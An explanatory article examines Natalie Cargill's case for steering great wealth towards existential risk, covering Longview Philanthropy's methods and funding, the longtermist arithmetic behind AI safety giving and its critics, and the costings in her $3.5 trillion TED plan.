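# Natalie Cargill's case for directing great wealth to existential risk

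## From the bar to advising wealthy donors

Natalie Cargill is a former London barrister who in 2018 founded Longview Philanthropy, which advises very wealthy people on giving their money away. Since then she has argued in print, on stage and in interviews that the rich could do far more good than they do, and that reducing existential risk deserves a good share of their money. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers harm on a global scale, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, whether or not humanity would recover.

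Cargill's case draws on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Hear This Idea's *Eve McCormick on Effective Altruism* divides the movement into an intellectual project (working out which causes and methods help most) and a practical one (putting time and money into the answers). Cargill works mainly on the practical side, advising wealthy donors. Her case also relies on longtermism, the view that it is particularly important to act now to safeguard future generations. Many effective altruists do not hold this view and give only to global health or animal welfare.

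### Leaving the law

Longview Philanthropy's staff biography, *Natalie Cargill*, lists a double first from Oxford, practice as a barrister at Serjeants' Inn Chambers in London, and work with the United Nations Human Rights Council. It gives no dates for the legal work. Cargill explained her change of career to Chris Anderson, the host of *The TED Interview*, in an episode released in May 2024. She said that as a lawyer she "wasn't really moving the needle on advancing rights for women and girls", and that she had come to see that some ways of helping people work far better than others.

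Those two remarks contain most of the reasoning behind Longview. Suppose one use of money does ten times as much good as another. An adviser who persuades a donor to move a $10 million gift from the worse use to the better one achieves as much as a fundraiser who finds nine more $10 million gifts for the worse one. A barrister who becomes an adviser to rich donors can redirect not only the hours of their own career but also sums that few barristers will ever earn.

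Much depends on the premise that good options differ so widely. This is easiest to check in global health, where researchers can count the deaths and illnesses that a programme prevents. Nobody can count prevented extinctions, so for the risks that Longview now concentrates on, the belief that the best grants are far better than the average rests much more on judgement and on analogy with fields where people can measure results.

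Cargill also saw unmet demand for advice. She said on the podcast that people who want to give away large sums and do it well are overwhelmed about where to start. This is plausible, because someone who has just sold a company may have hundreds of millions of dollars, no staff, no background in epidemiology or arms control, and requests from many charities that each have an interest in presenting themselves well.

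### Three tests for choosing a problem

On the podcast, Cargill described looking for problems that are "some combination of really large in scale, solvable and neglected". A problem is neglected if it receives little money and work for its size. Longview's staff use nearly the same tests. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, they favour currently neglected problems where they can make progress quickly and a solution would have a huge impact.

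Longview's own example is vaccine production. Before COVID-19, its staff looked for projects working on faster ways to make vaccines.

- *Scale:* a pandemic can kill millions of people.
- *Solvability:* faster production is a definite engineering goal, and every month saved means fewer infections before the vaccine arrives. Longview singled out this work as an unusually tractable way to stop pandemics.
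- *Neglectedness:* a company has little reason to pay for spare capacity against a disease that does not exist yet, so a donor's money is less likely to duplicate someone else's.

Effective altruists often write the three tests as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

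The middle units cancel, which leaves good per dollar. The three factors are, in order, scale, solvability and neglectedness. If two problems are equal in scale but one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion, an extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 10% and on the second by 0.1%. If the problems are also equally solvable, the extra money does a hundred times as much good when spent on the first problem.

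That condition may not hold, though. Some fields are small because people tried them without success, and the second factor will be low there. A bigger field may also offer a donor better organisations to fund. Cargill's phrase "some combination" does not commit her to multiplying the factors as the formula does, but it leaves open how much solvability a donor should give up for how much scale. Most of the argument over existential risk concerns this trade-off, because the scale is enormous and the solvability is hard to establish.

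### What Longview does for donors

A philanthropic adviser learns what a donor wants, researches the options, recommends some and reports on how they turned out, much as an investment adviser does for a saver. Longview Philanthropy describes its main clients as people who give more than $1 million a year and may come to give much more. It offers them briefings, introductions to experts and other donors, grant recommendations, checks on recipients and assessments of impact. Donors with over $100,000 to give can put money into private funds that Longview's staff manage. Anyone can give to the public Emerging Challenges Fund, which took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

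By Longview Philanthropy's account, staff first pick promising fields by the three tests, then draw up a long list of projects with help from outside experts. For the best of these, they ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, what would happen without it, how competent the key people are, and how it might fail or do harm. In a second round, they settle the open questions and add concrete predictions. If at least two team members then think the opportunity is exceptional, Longview recommends it to donors in a written report, which includes the best case against the grant and the probabilities staff assign to its main outcomes. After the grant is paid, staff check in with the recipient and consider, among other things, whether they would make the same grant again.

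This procedure is more demanding than most donors could manage alone, but it favours some causes over others. *Longview Philanthropy*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, gives the organisation's core priority as "safely navigating emerging technology", with most grants going to AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy. Longview has also recommended substantial grants in global health and animal welfare, but a donor who arrives with no cause in mind will hear most from specialists in a few catastrophic risks.

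Longview's focus has also narrowed. The July 2024 version of the EA Forum's entry *Longview Philanthropy* lists Longview's core areas in 2022 as existential risk reduction, global priorities research (academic work on which problems matter most) and longtermist reform of institutions. Longview Philanthropy's current team page, *About*, lists two grantmaking programmes, one on AI with ten people and one on nuclear weapons policy with four. Biosecurity remains one of Longview's aims but has no team of its own.

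### Who pays, and how much money moves

Donors pay nothing for the advice. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, describes everything Longview offers as free and independent. The EA Forum entry lists the supporters who cover Longview's running costs: Open Philanthropy, Martin and Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller, Rafael Albert, and several private philanthropists and foundations.

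Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its support for Longview has grown a great deal. By July 2022, according to the older EA Forum entry, Longview had received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and $15 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* records four grants towards operating costs in December 2023, totalling about $4.02 million, and a further grant of $15.16 million in October 2024. A later list from Open Philanthropy puts the October grant at $15.96 million, making the total for the two dates just under $20 million.

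Longview's staff do not depend on clients' fees, so they have one less reason to tell clients what they would like to hear. But they rely on funders who already share their priorities. Giving What We Can credits Longview with making charities less reliant on a few big funders, by vetting grants independently and bringing in new donors. That can be true of the grants while Longview's own budget depends heavily on the biggest funder in the field. This dependence matters to a donor who wants a second opinion on Open Philanthropy's view of the world.

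Longview Philanthropy reported directing over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects, but that figure is now out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of who pays for AI safety (research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm), cites a Longview staff member for a total of over $60 million, more than double the 2024 figure. Donors give most of this money themselves, on Longview's recommendation. The rest passes through Longview's own funds, of which the Frontier AI Fund is the best documented. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, it raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations.

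The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates Longview's 2026 figure at $350 million. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June, from $89 million to $266 million, and the estimate doubles that gain. A few very large gifts could explain the rise and might not be repeated in the second half, so the estimate is best read as a sign of fast growth. By the bulletin's figures, Longview ranks second among AI safety funders, far behind Coefficient Giving's $400 million in 2025. The real gap is probably somewhat wider, because Longview's $60 million seems to include nuclear and other work, while the $400 million is for AI safety alone.

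"Directed" is an imprecise word. Some of these donors would have given to similar projects without an adviser, so Longview adds to a cause only the money that would otherwise have gone somewhere less useful or stayed in the bank. Longview's investigators ask what would happen without each grant they consider, and the same question applies to the $60 million.

### Cargill's role and public work

Cargill no longer seems to run Longview Philanthropy. TED's speaker note, as copied in *Natalie Cargill* (2024) on TheTVDB, a volunteer-built television database, gives her title in April 2023 as founder and co-CEO. By May 2024 she was listed as founder and president, and her staff biography still gives that title. But the current team page lists Katie Hearsum as president, Simran Dhaliwal as chief executive, and Cargill, at the end, only as "Founder". Longview gives neither a date nor a reason for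 the change. Cargill led Longview when she gave the talks discussed below, so its present leaders may not share the views in them.

The earliest written source is *The Long View*, a 2021 collection of essays on policy, philanthropy and the long-term future that Cargill edited with the philosopher Tyler John. It includes her argument that donors should count future generations. The staff biography also lists talks on philanthropy at the University of Cambridge, King's College London and Web Summit, a large technology conference, an appearance on the BBC, and sessions for private family offices, which are firms that each manage a single rich family's money. The biography gives no dates for these.

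In her best-known work, a TED talk of April 2023, Cargill asks what the world could buy if the richest 1% gave away a tenth of their income, which she puts at $3.5 trillion. Longview published a research report alongside the talk and invited viewers to pledge 10% themselves. Longview Philanthropy's *What if the 1% gave 10%?* also links to a panel in which Cargill discussed the talk with Chris Anderson, Cari Tuna, the former poker professional Liv Boeree, and Taryn Jensen of the Giving Pledge, a campaign that asks billionaires to commit most of their wealth to charity. The panel was friendly. Tuna is one of the two main funders behind Open Philanthropy, and Jensen sits on Longview's advisory board.

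On 7 May 2024 Cargill gave an online talk on AI risk for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British organisation that stages public debates on philosophy and science. IAI's programme entry, *AI Risk*, describes the talk as a look back at the decade since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and at which of the pessimists' predictions had held up. It calls Cargill a "researcher in the field since 2014". Her Longview biography mentions no research on AI, so the phrase may mean only that she has followed the subject since then. In the forty-minute *TED Interview*, released on 23 May, she went over the $3.5 trillion plan again and said more about AI and what philanthropy is for. The interview appears to be her most recent public statement of any length.

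## Why future generations should count, and what donors can do about it

Cargill made her case for future generations in "Expanding the Moral Circle to Future Generations", the first chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021). The moral circle is the boundary around those whose welfare a person or society counts for its own sake. Most people today would put strangers inside it and a car outside it, however much they like the car. Her argument has five steps:

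1. Over history, moral circles have both widened and shrunk.
2. Moral progress was therefore not inevitable, and further progress isn't either.
3. Small groups of philanthropists and activists caused much of the progress of the last three centuries.
4. Future people are vast in number, and they cannot vote, trade or protest.
5. So donors who want to have the greatest effect should work to bring future people inside the circle.

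History supports the first two steps well. Farming turned bands of a few hundred people into much larger societies, which widened the moral circle but also created hierarchies of class and gender. Plato wanted Greeks to stop enslaving other Greeks, but he didn't extend this to anyone else. Later, loyalty to the city gave way to loyalty to the nation, while European slave traders took 12.5 million people from Africa. Cargill adds psychological evidence, including a 2013 experiment in which J. K. Hamlin and colleagues found that infants preferred puppets that shared their taste in snacks. The experiment is weak evidence about slavery, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

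### John Howard and the abolitionists

Cargill's main example for the third step is the prison reformer John Howard. In 1755 French raiders captured Howard's ship on its way to Portugal and threw him into a dungeon. After his release, he persuaded the British authorities to get his fellow captives out. Nearly eighteen years later he became High Sheriff of Bedfordshire, which made him responsible for the local jail. English jails were private businesses funded by fees from prisoners, so people who could not pay often stayed locked up after they were acquitted.

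Howard visited nearly every county jail in England and Wales and took his evidence to the House of Commons. Parliament passed two acts. One made counties pay for their jails, and the other required clean water, sewers and better food. Howard had both printed at his own expense and sent to every prison in England, then revisited the jails and found that they were not complying. He went on to inspect prisons across Europe, making over 350 visits to more than 230 jails, and published the results in a 500-page book. The travel and the book cost him £30,000, which Cargill estimates is about £3.5 million after inflation. He died of jail fever in 1790. Elizabeth Fry later copied his method of collecting evidence and taking it to Parliament, and her efforts led to the Gaols Acts of 1823 and 1835.

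The second example is the American Anti-Slavery Society. Its funders were Arthur and Lewis Tappan, Gerrit Smith, and many small donors recruited by women fundraisers. Cargill writes that within two years it was larger, relative to population, than the National Rifle Association. It ran a campaign of a million tracts, and slaveholders offered $50,000 for Lewis Tappan's head. Her source for the society's growth is a web page in the Alliance for Charitable Reform's series "philanthropic achievement of the week".

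Cargill draws four lessons for donors:

- *Long horizons:* they should take on projects that may need centuries to pay off in full.
- *Risky bets:* Howard's one success, she thinks, would have been worth the time of "literally millions of advocates".
- *Neglected causes:* this is one of her three tests for choosing a problem. Eighteenth-century donors who followed fashion paid for charity schools and left the dungeons alone.
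- *A wider moral circle:* later campaigners can build on each gain, as Fry built on Howard's.

### How much of the progress did philanthropists cause?

Cargill picked these cases from among the successes. Knowing what a donor can expect would require a list of everyone who spent a fortune on moral reform, including those now forgotten, and some idea of what would have happened without the reformers who succeeded. She concedes that nobody knows how many prison reformers failed before Howard.

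Cargill's own chapter contains some possible failures. Mozi, Jesus, Seneca and the Buddhist writer Shantideva all urged concern for every human being or every sentient one, and some of them had patrons. Slavery continued for a thousand years or more after they died. So something besides the quality of the reformers probably changed after 1700, and Cargill says she is not certain what. Her candidates include rising literacy, liberal individualism, the momentum each movement gave the next, and the medieval church's opposition to cousin marriage, which broke up clans. If these were the main causes, the Tappans may only have brought abolition forward by some years. Britain, France and Brazil all ended slavery in the nineteenth century without relying on an American society, and ending it in the United States took a civil war. Howard's case is stronger, because one can trace the evidence he gathered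 to two acts of Parliament.

Cargill replies that one great success can make up for many failed bets. Whether it does depends on the cost of an attempt, the chance of success, the size of the benefit, and the share of it that would not have happened anyway, and she doesn't give these figures. Another chapter in the book credits the best short-term charities with saving about 4 lives per £10,000. At that rate, Howard's £3.5 million would save 1,400 lives. If one such project in a thousand succeeds, the success must do as much good as saving 1.4 million lives to match them. Howard's might, since Cargill credits prison reform with helping many millions of people, though a cleaner jail is worth much less than a life. If only one in a million succeeds, the success must do as much good as saving 1.4 billion lives.

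In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney raise two more doubts about trying to improve humanity's values. The field is crowded, because talented people have pushed values in competing directions for thousands of years. It is also unclear how to make an improvement last. The first doubt is weaker against Cargill, since few of those people campaigned for future generations. The second is more serious, because her own first premise is that moral circles can shrink again.

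### From future people to extinction risk

Future people are an extreme case of exclusion because they can neither testify, as prisoners could, nor revolt, as slaves could. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also note that future people cannot take part in politics or markets, and infer that some good ways of helping them probably remain untried. Cargill counted only two countries whose constitutions gave future generations even basic protection. She asks donors to support legal representation for future generations, a culture that looks further ahead, research, and work on specific dangers. Amanda Askell's chapter on AI safety covers one of these dangers.

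The analogy with Howard does not hold for extinction, though. Howard's prisoners existed whatever he did, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. Someone can care about everyone who will ever live without thinking it good that more people live. Cargill does not argue in her chapter that more lives would be good. In the introduction, she and John call conscious experience uniquely precious and suggest that its disappearance would be a terrible loss, but they leave the detailed argument to the second chapter.

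In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend strong longtermism, the claim that in many situations the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do. They start from the premises that the future could hold an enormous number of people and that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. They say that if you could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, you should save the two.

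Their argument also requires some effects to last. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and lasting control of the world by AI systems with bad values could be another.

### One life per pound

The chapter's sum for AI goes as follows:

1. Ten billion people per century for a billion years (ten million centuries) makes 10<sup>17</sup> people.
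2. A 0.1% chance of lasting that long gives 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, expected future people.
3. Suppose £1 billion of grants cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe that ruins this future by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. That saves 10<sup>14</sup> ÷ 10<sup>5</sup> = one billion lives in expectation.
4. The cost is therefore £1 per life, against £2,500 for the best short-term charities.

The inputs can thus be too generous by a combined factor of 2,500 before the two options tie. Some of the inputs are very uncertain, so even a margin this large may not be safe.

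The 0.001% comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of that risk. The first figure is well below the median answer of 5% in the surveys they cite. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the arguments for AI catastrophe also weaken the wider case for longtermism, because many longtermists rank AI as the leading risk. The second figure is a guess, and Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They also wrote when the only major foundation focused on the problem was spending under $30 million a year. That foundation, now Coefficient Giving, spent more than ten times as much in 2025, so another $1 billion would probably reduce the risk by less now than it would have then.

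This guess matters a lot because AI safety is the only current option in their paper that beats malaria bednets on an estimate of 100 trillion future people. On that estimate, $100 saves 100 lives through AI safety, 0.02 through pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 through further asteroid detection, compared with 0.025 through bednets. Pandemic and asteroid work beats bednets only on much larger population estimates, which rely on a chance of space settlement or conscious digital minds.

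The population figure has drawn the most detailed criticism. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who avert one catastrophe still face all the later ones. A companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, gives a formula for this. If each century is worth *v* and carries a constant extinction risk *r*, then cutting this century's risk by *f* percentage points is worth *fv/r*. With ten billion lives per century and the chapter's cut of 0.001%, the sum becomes:

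| Extinction risk per century | Lives saved by £1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| The chapter's 100 trillion people | 1 billion | £1 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | £10 |
| 1% | 10 million | £100 |
| 20% | 500,000 | £2,000 |
| *Best short-term charities* | *400,000* | *£2,500* |

The advantage almost disappears if the risk is 20% per century, which is close to what several prominent longtermists estimate for this century. Thorstad also cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if birth rates settle below replacement, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion, the cost is about £3,300 per life, and the charities save lives for less.

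*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, reaches the related result that the more likely extinction is, the less a society gains from investing in the long term, including in its own survival. It concludes that societies need binding treaties and institutions to make up for this weak incentive.

There are good replies to Thorstad. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that humanity faces the danger from advanced AI once rather than every century, and that a safe and very powerful AI might remove the other risks. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that we should give some real probability to reaching a state of almost no risk, and that even a low probability keeps the expected value very large. The arithmetic supports this. A constant risk would have to be below one in a million per century for humanity to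 have a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. But we get the same 100 trillion by giving a 99.9% probability to an early end and 0.1% to lasting safety. The drawback is that nearly all the value then comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-thousand probability.

The table also keeps the cut in risk at 0.001%, which is too low for people who are pessimistic about AI. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, and still thinks £1 billion removes a hundredth of it, gets a cut of 0.1%. If the total risk is 20% per century, that works out at £20 per life, counting future generations. This person hardly needs to count them to justify the donation, because 0.1% of the eight billion people alive today is eight million lives, at £125 each. With the chapter's cautious cut of 0.001%, counting only people alive today raises the cost to £12,500 per life, five times the charities' figure. The case for donating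 therefore depends most on future generations for donors who think the risk is small.

### Objections from ethics and uncertainty

On a person-affecting view, we should make people's lives go well but have no reason to create more people. Extinction deprives nobody of a future life, because the people who would have lived it never exist. Greaves and colleagues accept that this weakens the usual case against extinction. They reply that AI could also determine how well a large future population lives, and donors who hold this view can care about that. Their reply works for a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever, but not for an AI that kills everyone and has no feelings itself, because nobody would be left whose life could go better.

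A second objection is that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of speeding up science. They reply that we can still act on our best estimates, and that it is too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is reasonable, but the 0.001% is a net figure, so it must account for any work that backfires. Greaves and colleagues named OpenAI as one place doing useful work on AI's values. OpenAI has since become a leading developer of the technology that worried them, and it is still hard to say whether supporting it in 2021 lowered the risk.

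The argument also relies on tiny probabilities. On the chapter's figures, a £10,000 gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. Most people would rather save a thousand lives for certain than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion, although the gamble saves a thousand times as many on average. Greaves and MacAskill cite a reply by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which considers a chain of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of success than the last and a far bigger prize. Anyone who won't follow the chain to its end must at some point refuse an arbitrarily larger prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower, which also seems wrong.

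Greaves and MacAskill add that the odds are less extreme for society as a whole. They are also less extreme for Cargill's richest clients, since a gift of £100 million would have a one-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe. That is about the risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride, and people wear helmets to reduce that risk. But most of the value also depends on humanity lasting a billion years afterwards. With the chapter's one-in-a-thousand chance of that, the odds of securing that value fall to about one in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill list this problem among the weakest points in their case, along with unpredictability and the cost-effectiveness figures.

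Even if every reply succeeds, together they support less than Cargill asks for in her chapter. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case establishes only "minimal" longtermism, the view that donors, some policymakers and people choosing careers should put much more into reducing a few technological risks. The standard case does not show that changing laws, culture or moral values would do comparable good. They cite Longview's website as an example of the broader outlook. Longview has since narrowed its focus, which brings it closer to the minimal version.

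Cargill's proposals for law and culture may be easier to justify over a shorter horizon. Schmidt and Barrett describe a "medium longtermism" that focuses mainly on the next few thousand years. Institutions that represent future people could plausibly improve lives over that period, and the argument for them doesn't depend on a billion-year future or on the view that creating more people is good.

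## What $3.5 trillion a year could pay for

In her 2021 chapter, Cargill asked donors to think in centuries, but the case she made in her TED talk in Vancouver in April 2023 doesn't depend on any view about future people. She argued that the rich could pay to solve many of the world's worst problems at modest cost to themselves. TED released the talk, *How to solve the world's biggest problems* (2023), as a podcast that September. A Longview Philanthropy fact sheet with the same title, from the time of the talk, gives the sums behind it. In a longer report for Longview, Fin Moorhouse, Riley Harris, Tyler John, Kit Harris and Cargill later revised several of these figures.

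### Borlaug's wheat

Cargill opened with Norman Borlaug, an American agronomist. The world population grew quickly after the Second World War, and by the 1960s some scientists thought mass famine was inevitable. Borlaug had already spent years breeding wheat in Mexico, with help from the Mexican government and money from the Rockefeller Foundation. According to TwinMind's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems*, an automated summary of the video, the foundation gave $100,000 a year in the 1940s. Borlaug's team bred wheat with much bigger grains, but the plants fell over under the weight, so the team bred plants with shorter, stronger stems. The new varieties also resisted disease. World cereal production tripled within fifty years, and Longview Philanthropy credits the work with saving hundreds of millions of lives.

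As with John Howard, Cargill picked an example that succeeded, and the foundation shares the credit, since farmers also needed fertiliser, irrigation and governments willing to spread the new seed. But the foundation spent so little that even a small part of the credit would make this one of the best grants ever. Her other examples are Katharine McCormick, who paid for the development of the contraceptive pill; the 80 million Americans whose donations funded the polio vaccine; and the Pugwash conferences, which helped build the trust behind Cold War arms treaties.

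In these cases, donors paid for research or meetings, and governments or companies then did most of the expensive work. Most of the $3.5 trillion would instead be spent on providing things such as pipes, clinics and cash payments at full scale. These cases therefore support the plan's smaller budget items for research better than its largest budget items.

### Where the money comes from

In Cargill's thought experiment, the richest 1% of the world's people each give 10% of their income or 2.5% of their net worth every year, whichever is higher. The net worth figure is higher for anyone whose net worth is more than four times their income. Someone with an income of $60,000 and few assets would give $6,000. A retired person with the same income and a $1 million house would give $25,000, which is over 40% of their income. A billionaire could follow the rule much more easily, since their fortune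 could keep growing if it earned 3% a year above inflation.

Longview Philanthropy works out the revenue from these estimates:

- *Income:* the top 1% of earners receive slightly more than 19% of world income, which is between $96.5 trillion and $122 trillion.
- *Wealth:* the wealthiest 1% own between $211.5 trillion and $234.6 trillion.
- *Existing giving:* Americans give about $485 billion a year and own 31% of the world's wealth. If every country gave at that rate, the total would be about $1.56 trillion. The fact sheet has "less than $1.5 trillion", which the later report corrects to $1.6 trillion.

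| Trillions of dollars a year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the top earners' income | 1.80 | 2.38 |
| 2.5% of the top wealth holders' net worth | 5.29 | 5.87 |
| Existing giving, at most | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| *Extra money from the income rule alone* | *0.30* | *0.88* |
| *Extra money from the wealth rule* | *3.79* | *4.37* |

The headline figure still holds after the correction to existing giving. The subtraction is also cautious, because most countries give less than the United States and people outside the 1% would presumably keep giving.

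The $3.5 trillion comes from the wealth rule, but the title of Longview's report, "What if the 1% gave 10%?", refers only to the income rule. The income rule would raise under $1 trillion extra and pay for at most a quarter of the plan. The wealth rule would raise the same amount as a levy of 22% to 33% on the top earners' income.

The top earners and the top wealth holders are also different groups. A young surgeon with student debts may belong only to the first, and a retired couple with a house in central London only to the second. The wealthiest 1% own more than any other 1% of people, so 2.5% of the top earners' wealth must be less than the table shows. According to TwinMind, Cargill told her audience that $60,000 after tax puts a single person in the global 1%. That threshold is based on income, so many of the listeners who meet it are not the people whose wealth would pay for the plan.

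### The eleven budget lines

| What the money is for | Fact sheet ($ billion) | Later report ($ billion) | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water and sanitation for everyone | 1,030 | 1,220 | 13 years (15 in the report) |
| Doubling clean energy research | 840 | 662 | Until 2050 |
| Ending hunger and malnutrition | 336 | 341 | 10 years of investment |
| Preventing pandemics | 300 | 297 | Mostly equipment, bought once |
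| Halving factory farming | 290 | 222 | Until 2050 |
| Ending extreme poverty | 260 | 258 | 1 year |
| Suppressing tuberculosis, malaria and HIV | 228 | 219 | 12 years for tuberculosis, about 30 for malaria |
| Contraception, maternal and newborn care | 173 | 175 | 5 years |
| Suppressing neglected tropical diseases | 46 | 53 | About 15 years |
| Quadrupling donors' spending on nuclear risk | 2 | 6 | Permanent |
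| Ten times the funding for AI safety | 1 | 1.5 | 1 year |
| **Total** | **3,506** | **3,454.5** | |

Six of the eleven lines changed by 15% or more, and the nuclear line tripled. Longview Philanthropy describes its revisions as small, usually a few percentage points, which is true of the other five. The total hardly changed because the estimated costs of energy and farming fell while that of water rose. For energy, the fact sheet multiplies $30 billion a year by 28 years, whereas the report assumes that unspent money earns 3% a year above inflation.

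In her talk, Cargill also went further than the fact sheet by offering to end factory farming by 2050, according to two automated summaries, TwinMind's and Video Highlight's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems*. The budget pays only for halving it.

Pandemics, nuclear risk and AI safety together get $303 billion, or 8.6% of the fact sheet's total. AI safety alone gets 0.03%. These shares are a poor guide to Cargill's priorities because small fields cost little to expand, which is part of what makes neglected problems attractive on her three tests. The amounts also cover different periods, since AI safety gets one year of funding while nuclear work gets an endowment. Giving AI safety $1 billion a year permanently would require about $33 billion invested at 3% above inflation, or nearly 1% of the budget.

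Cargill emphasized how small these sums are. According to TwinMind, she said that the $2 billion for nuclear risk is less than people spend on novelty socks in a year, and the $1 billion for AI safety is less than they spend on pet toys. Together they equal 2.5% of a $120 billion fortune, so one of the world's richest people could pay for both alone under the wealth rule.

### The pandemic plan

The pandemic plan has four parts:

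| Part | How Longview reaches the cost | Fact sheet ($ billion) | Later report ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing wastewater at 328 US ports of entry | $500 million to start, then $300 million a year for ten years | 3.2 | 3 |
| Converting factories to make vaccines | Four times a $3.19 billion scheme | 13 | 15 |
| Respirators for essential workers | $250 each for over 900 million people | 230 | 239 |
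| Germ-killing lights in hospitals and 100 airports | $10 per square foot | 22 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **268** | **297** |

Wastewater tests would detect a new pathogen early, and testing at American borders would help other countries because pandemic germs travel easily. A $3.19 billion vaccine scheme would make 8 billion doses in six months. Longview wants 16 billion doses in three months, which would require four times the capacity. Far-UVC lights emit a kind of ultraviolet that kills germs in the air and appears to be safe for skin and eyes.

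The costs listed in the fact sheet add up to about $32 billion less than its $300 billion total. The report makes up most of the difference by allowing 150 square feet for each hospital bed instead of 75, which adds about $18 billion, and by including more respirators.

Around 95% of the fact sheet's $268 billion depends on unit costs that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, gave Longview in conversation. Outsiders can't easily check them, and an error in the respirator price would matter most. At $400 per respirator, the same stockpile would cost $368 billion, more than the whole pandemic budget.

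Respirators also do little to prevent a pandemic, but they would keep nurses, engineers and food suppliers at work during one. In a very severe outbreak, that could prevent a disaster from becoming a collapse, so the stockpile may be the most important part for anyone worried about existential risk. But the parts that might stop an outbreak early, or end it sooner, cost only about $38 billion by the fact sheet's figures.

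Longview Philanthropy points out that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, over fifty times the price of the plan. That comparison assumes the plan would have worked, but even a 2% chance of preventing another pandemic on that scale would make it worth the money.

### The nuclear endowment

Donors spent just under $50 million on nuclear weapons policy in 2020. In the fact sheet, Longview Philanthropy proposes a $2 billion endowment that earns 7.5% a year:

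$2 billion × 7.5% = $150 million

$150 million + $50 million = $200 million, or four times the existing amount

This works in the first year, but to last forever the fund has to keep up with inflation. The 7.5% seems to be a return before inflation, since Longview compares it with the average return on American shares. If the fund spent the whole return each year, the endowment would stay at $2 billion while prices rose. With inflation at 2.5%, it would lose half its purchasing power in 28 years.

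The report assumes a 3% return after inflation. At that rate, $2 billion yields $60 million a year, which only about doubles existing spending. Quadrupling it takes $6 billion. A footnote in the report describes the talk's $2 billion as the cost of doubling, but the fact sheet and both summaries of the talk give it as the cost of quadrupling, so the figure the audience heard was about a third of the correct one. The correction makes little difference to the plan as a whole, since $6 billion is still under 0.2% of the budget.

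It is harder to say what the money would achieve. The pandemic budget at least pays for equipment with a known use. The nuclear budget pays for research, advocacy and meetings between experts and officials, and quadrupling that spending would not necessarily cut the risk by three quarters. Existing donors might also leave the field once a large endowment was paying for most of it. Longview Philanthropy names two groups that could use more money, the Nuclear Information Project, which tracks arsenals with satellite images and public records requests, and the Council on Strategic Risks, which proposes policies. In favour of the grant, a nuclear war could kill as many people in days as the Second World War did, and the history of false alarms suggests that modest improvements in procedure could matter a great deal.

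### Would the plan work?

Most of the projects funded by one year of giving would take longer than a year to finish. Water, energy, hunger and farming account for $2.5 trillion of the fact sheet's budget, but only about $150 billion of that would be spent in the first year. The $260 billion for extreme poverty, by contrast, would all be spent within a year. Some families would have bought livestock or started businesses by then, but others would need the same help again. Repeating that help would take about 7% of the second year's money if the 1% kept giving. If they stopped, many people would fall back below the poverty line.

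The evidence for cash payments is good. Longview Philanthropy cites a trial covering more than 10,000 households in Kenya, in which neighbours who received nothing also benefited and prices hardly rose. Payments to over 600 million people might raise prices more, especially where bad roads make it hard for traders to bring in extra goods.

Several lines could cost more than the table shows:

- *Hunger:* the $336 billion assumes that private investors add $52 billion a year. Longview Philanthropy notes that the cost would rise to $865 billion if donors had to pay that as well. This alone would take the whole plan to about $4 trillion, above the low estimate of revenue.
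- *Water:* for a version of the plan that goes straight to full access, the report has a range of $761 billion to $1.69 trillion.
- *Poverty:* Longview starts from $100 billion, adds 50% for people included by mistake, 50% for larger payments and 15% for overheads. That makes $259 billion, which leaves no room for the inflation adjustment that Longview also mentions.

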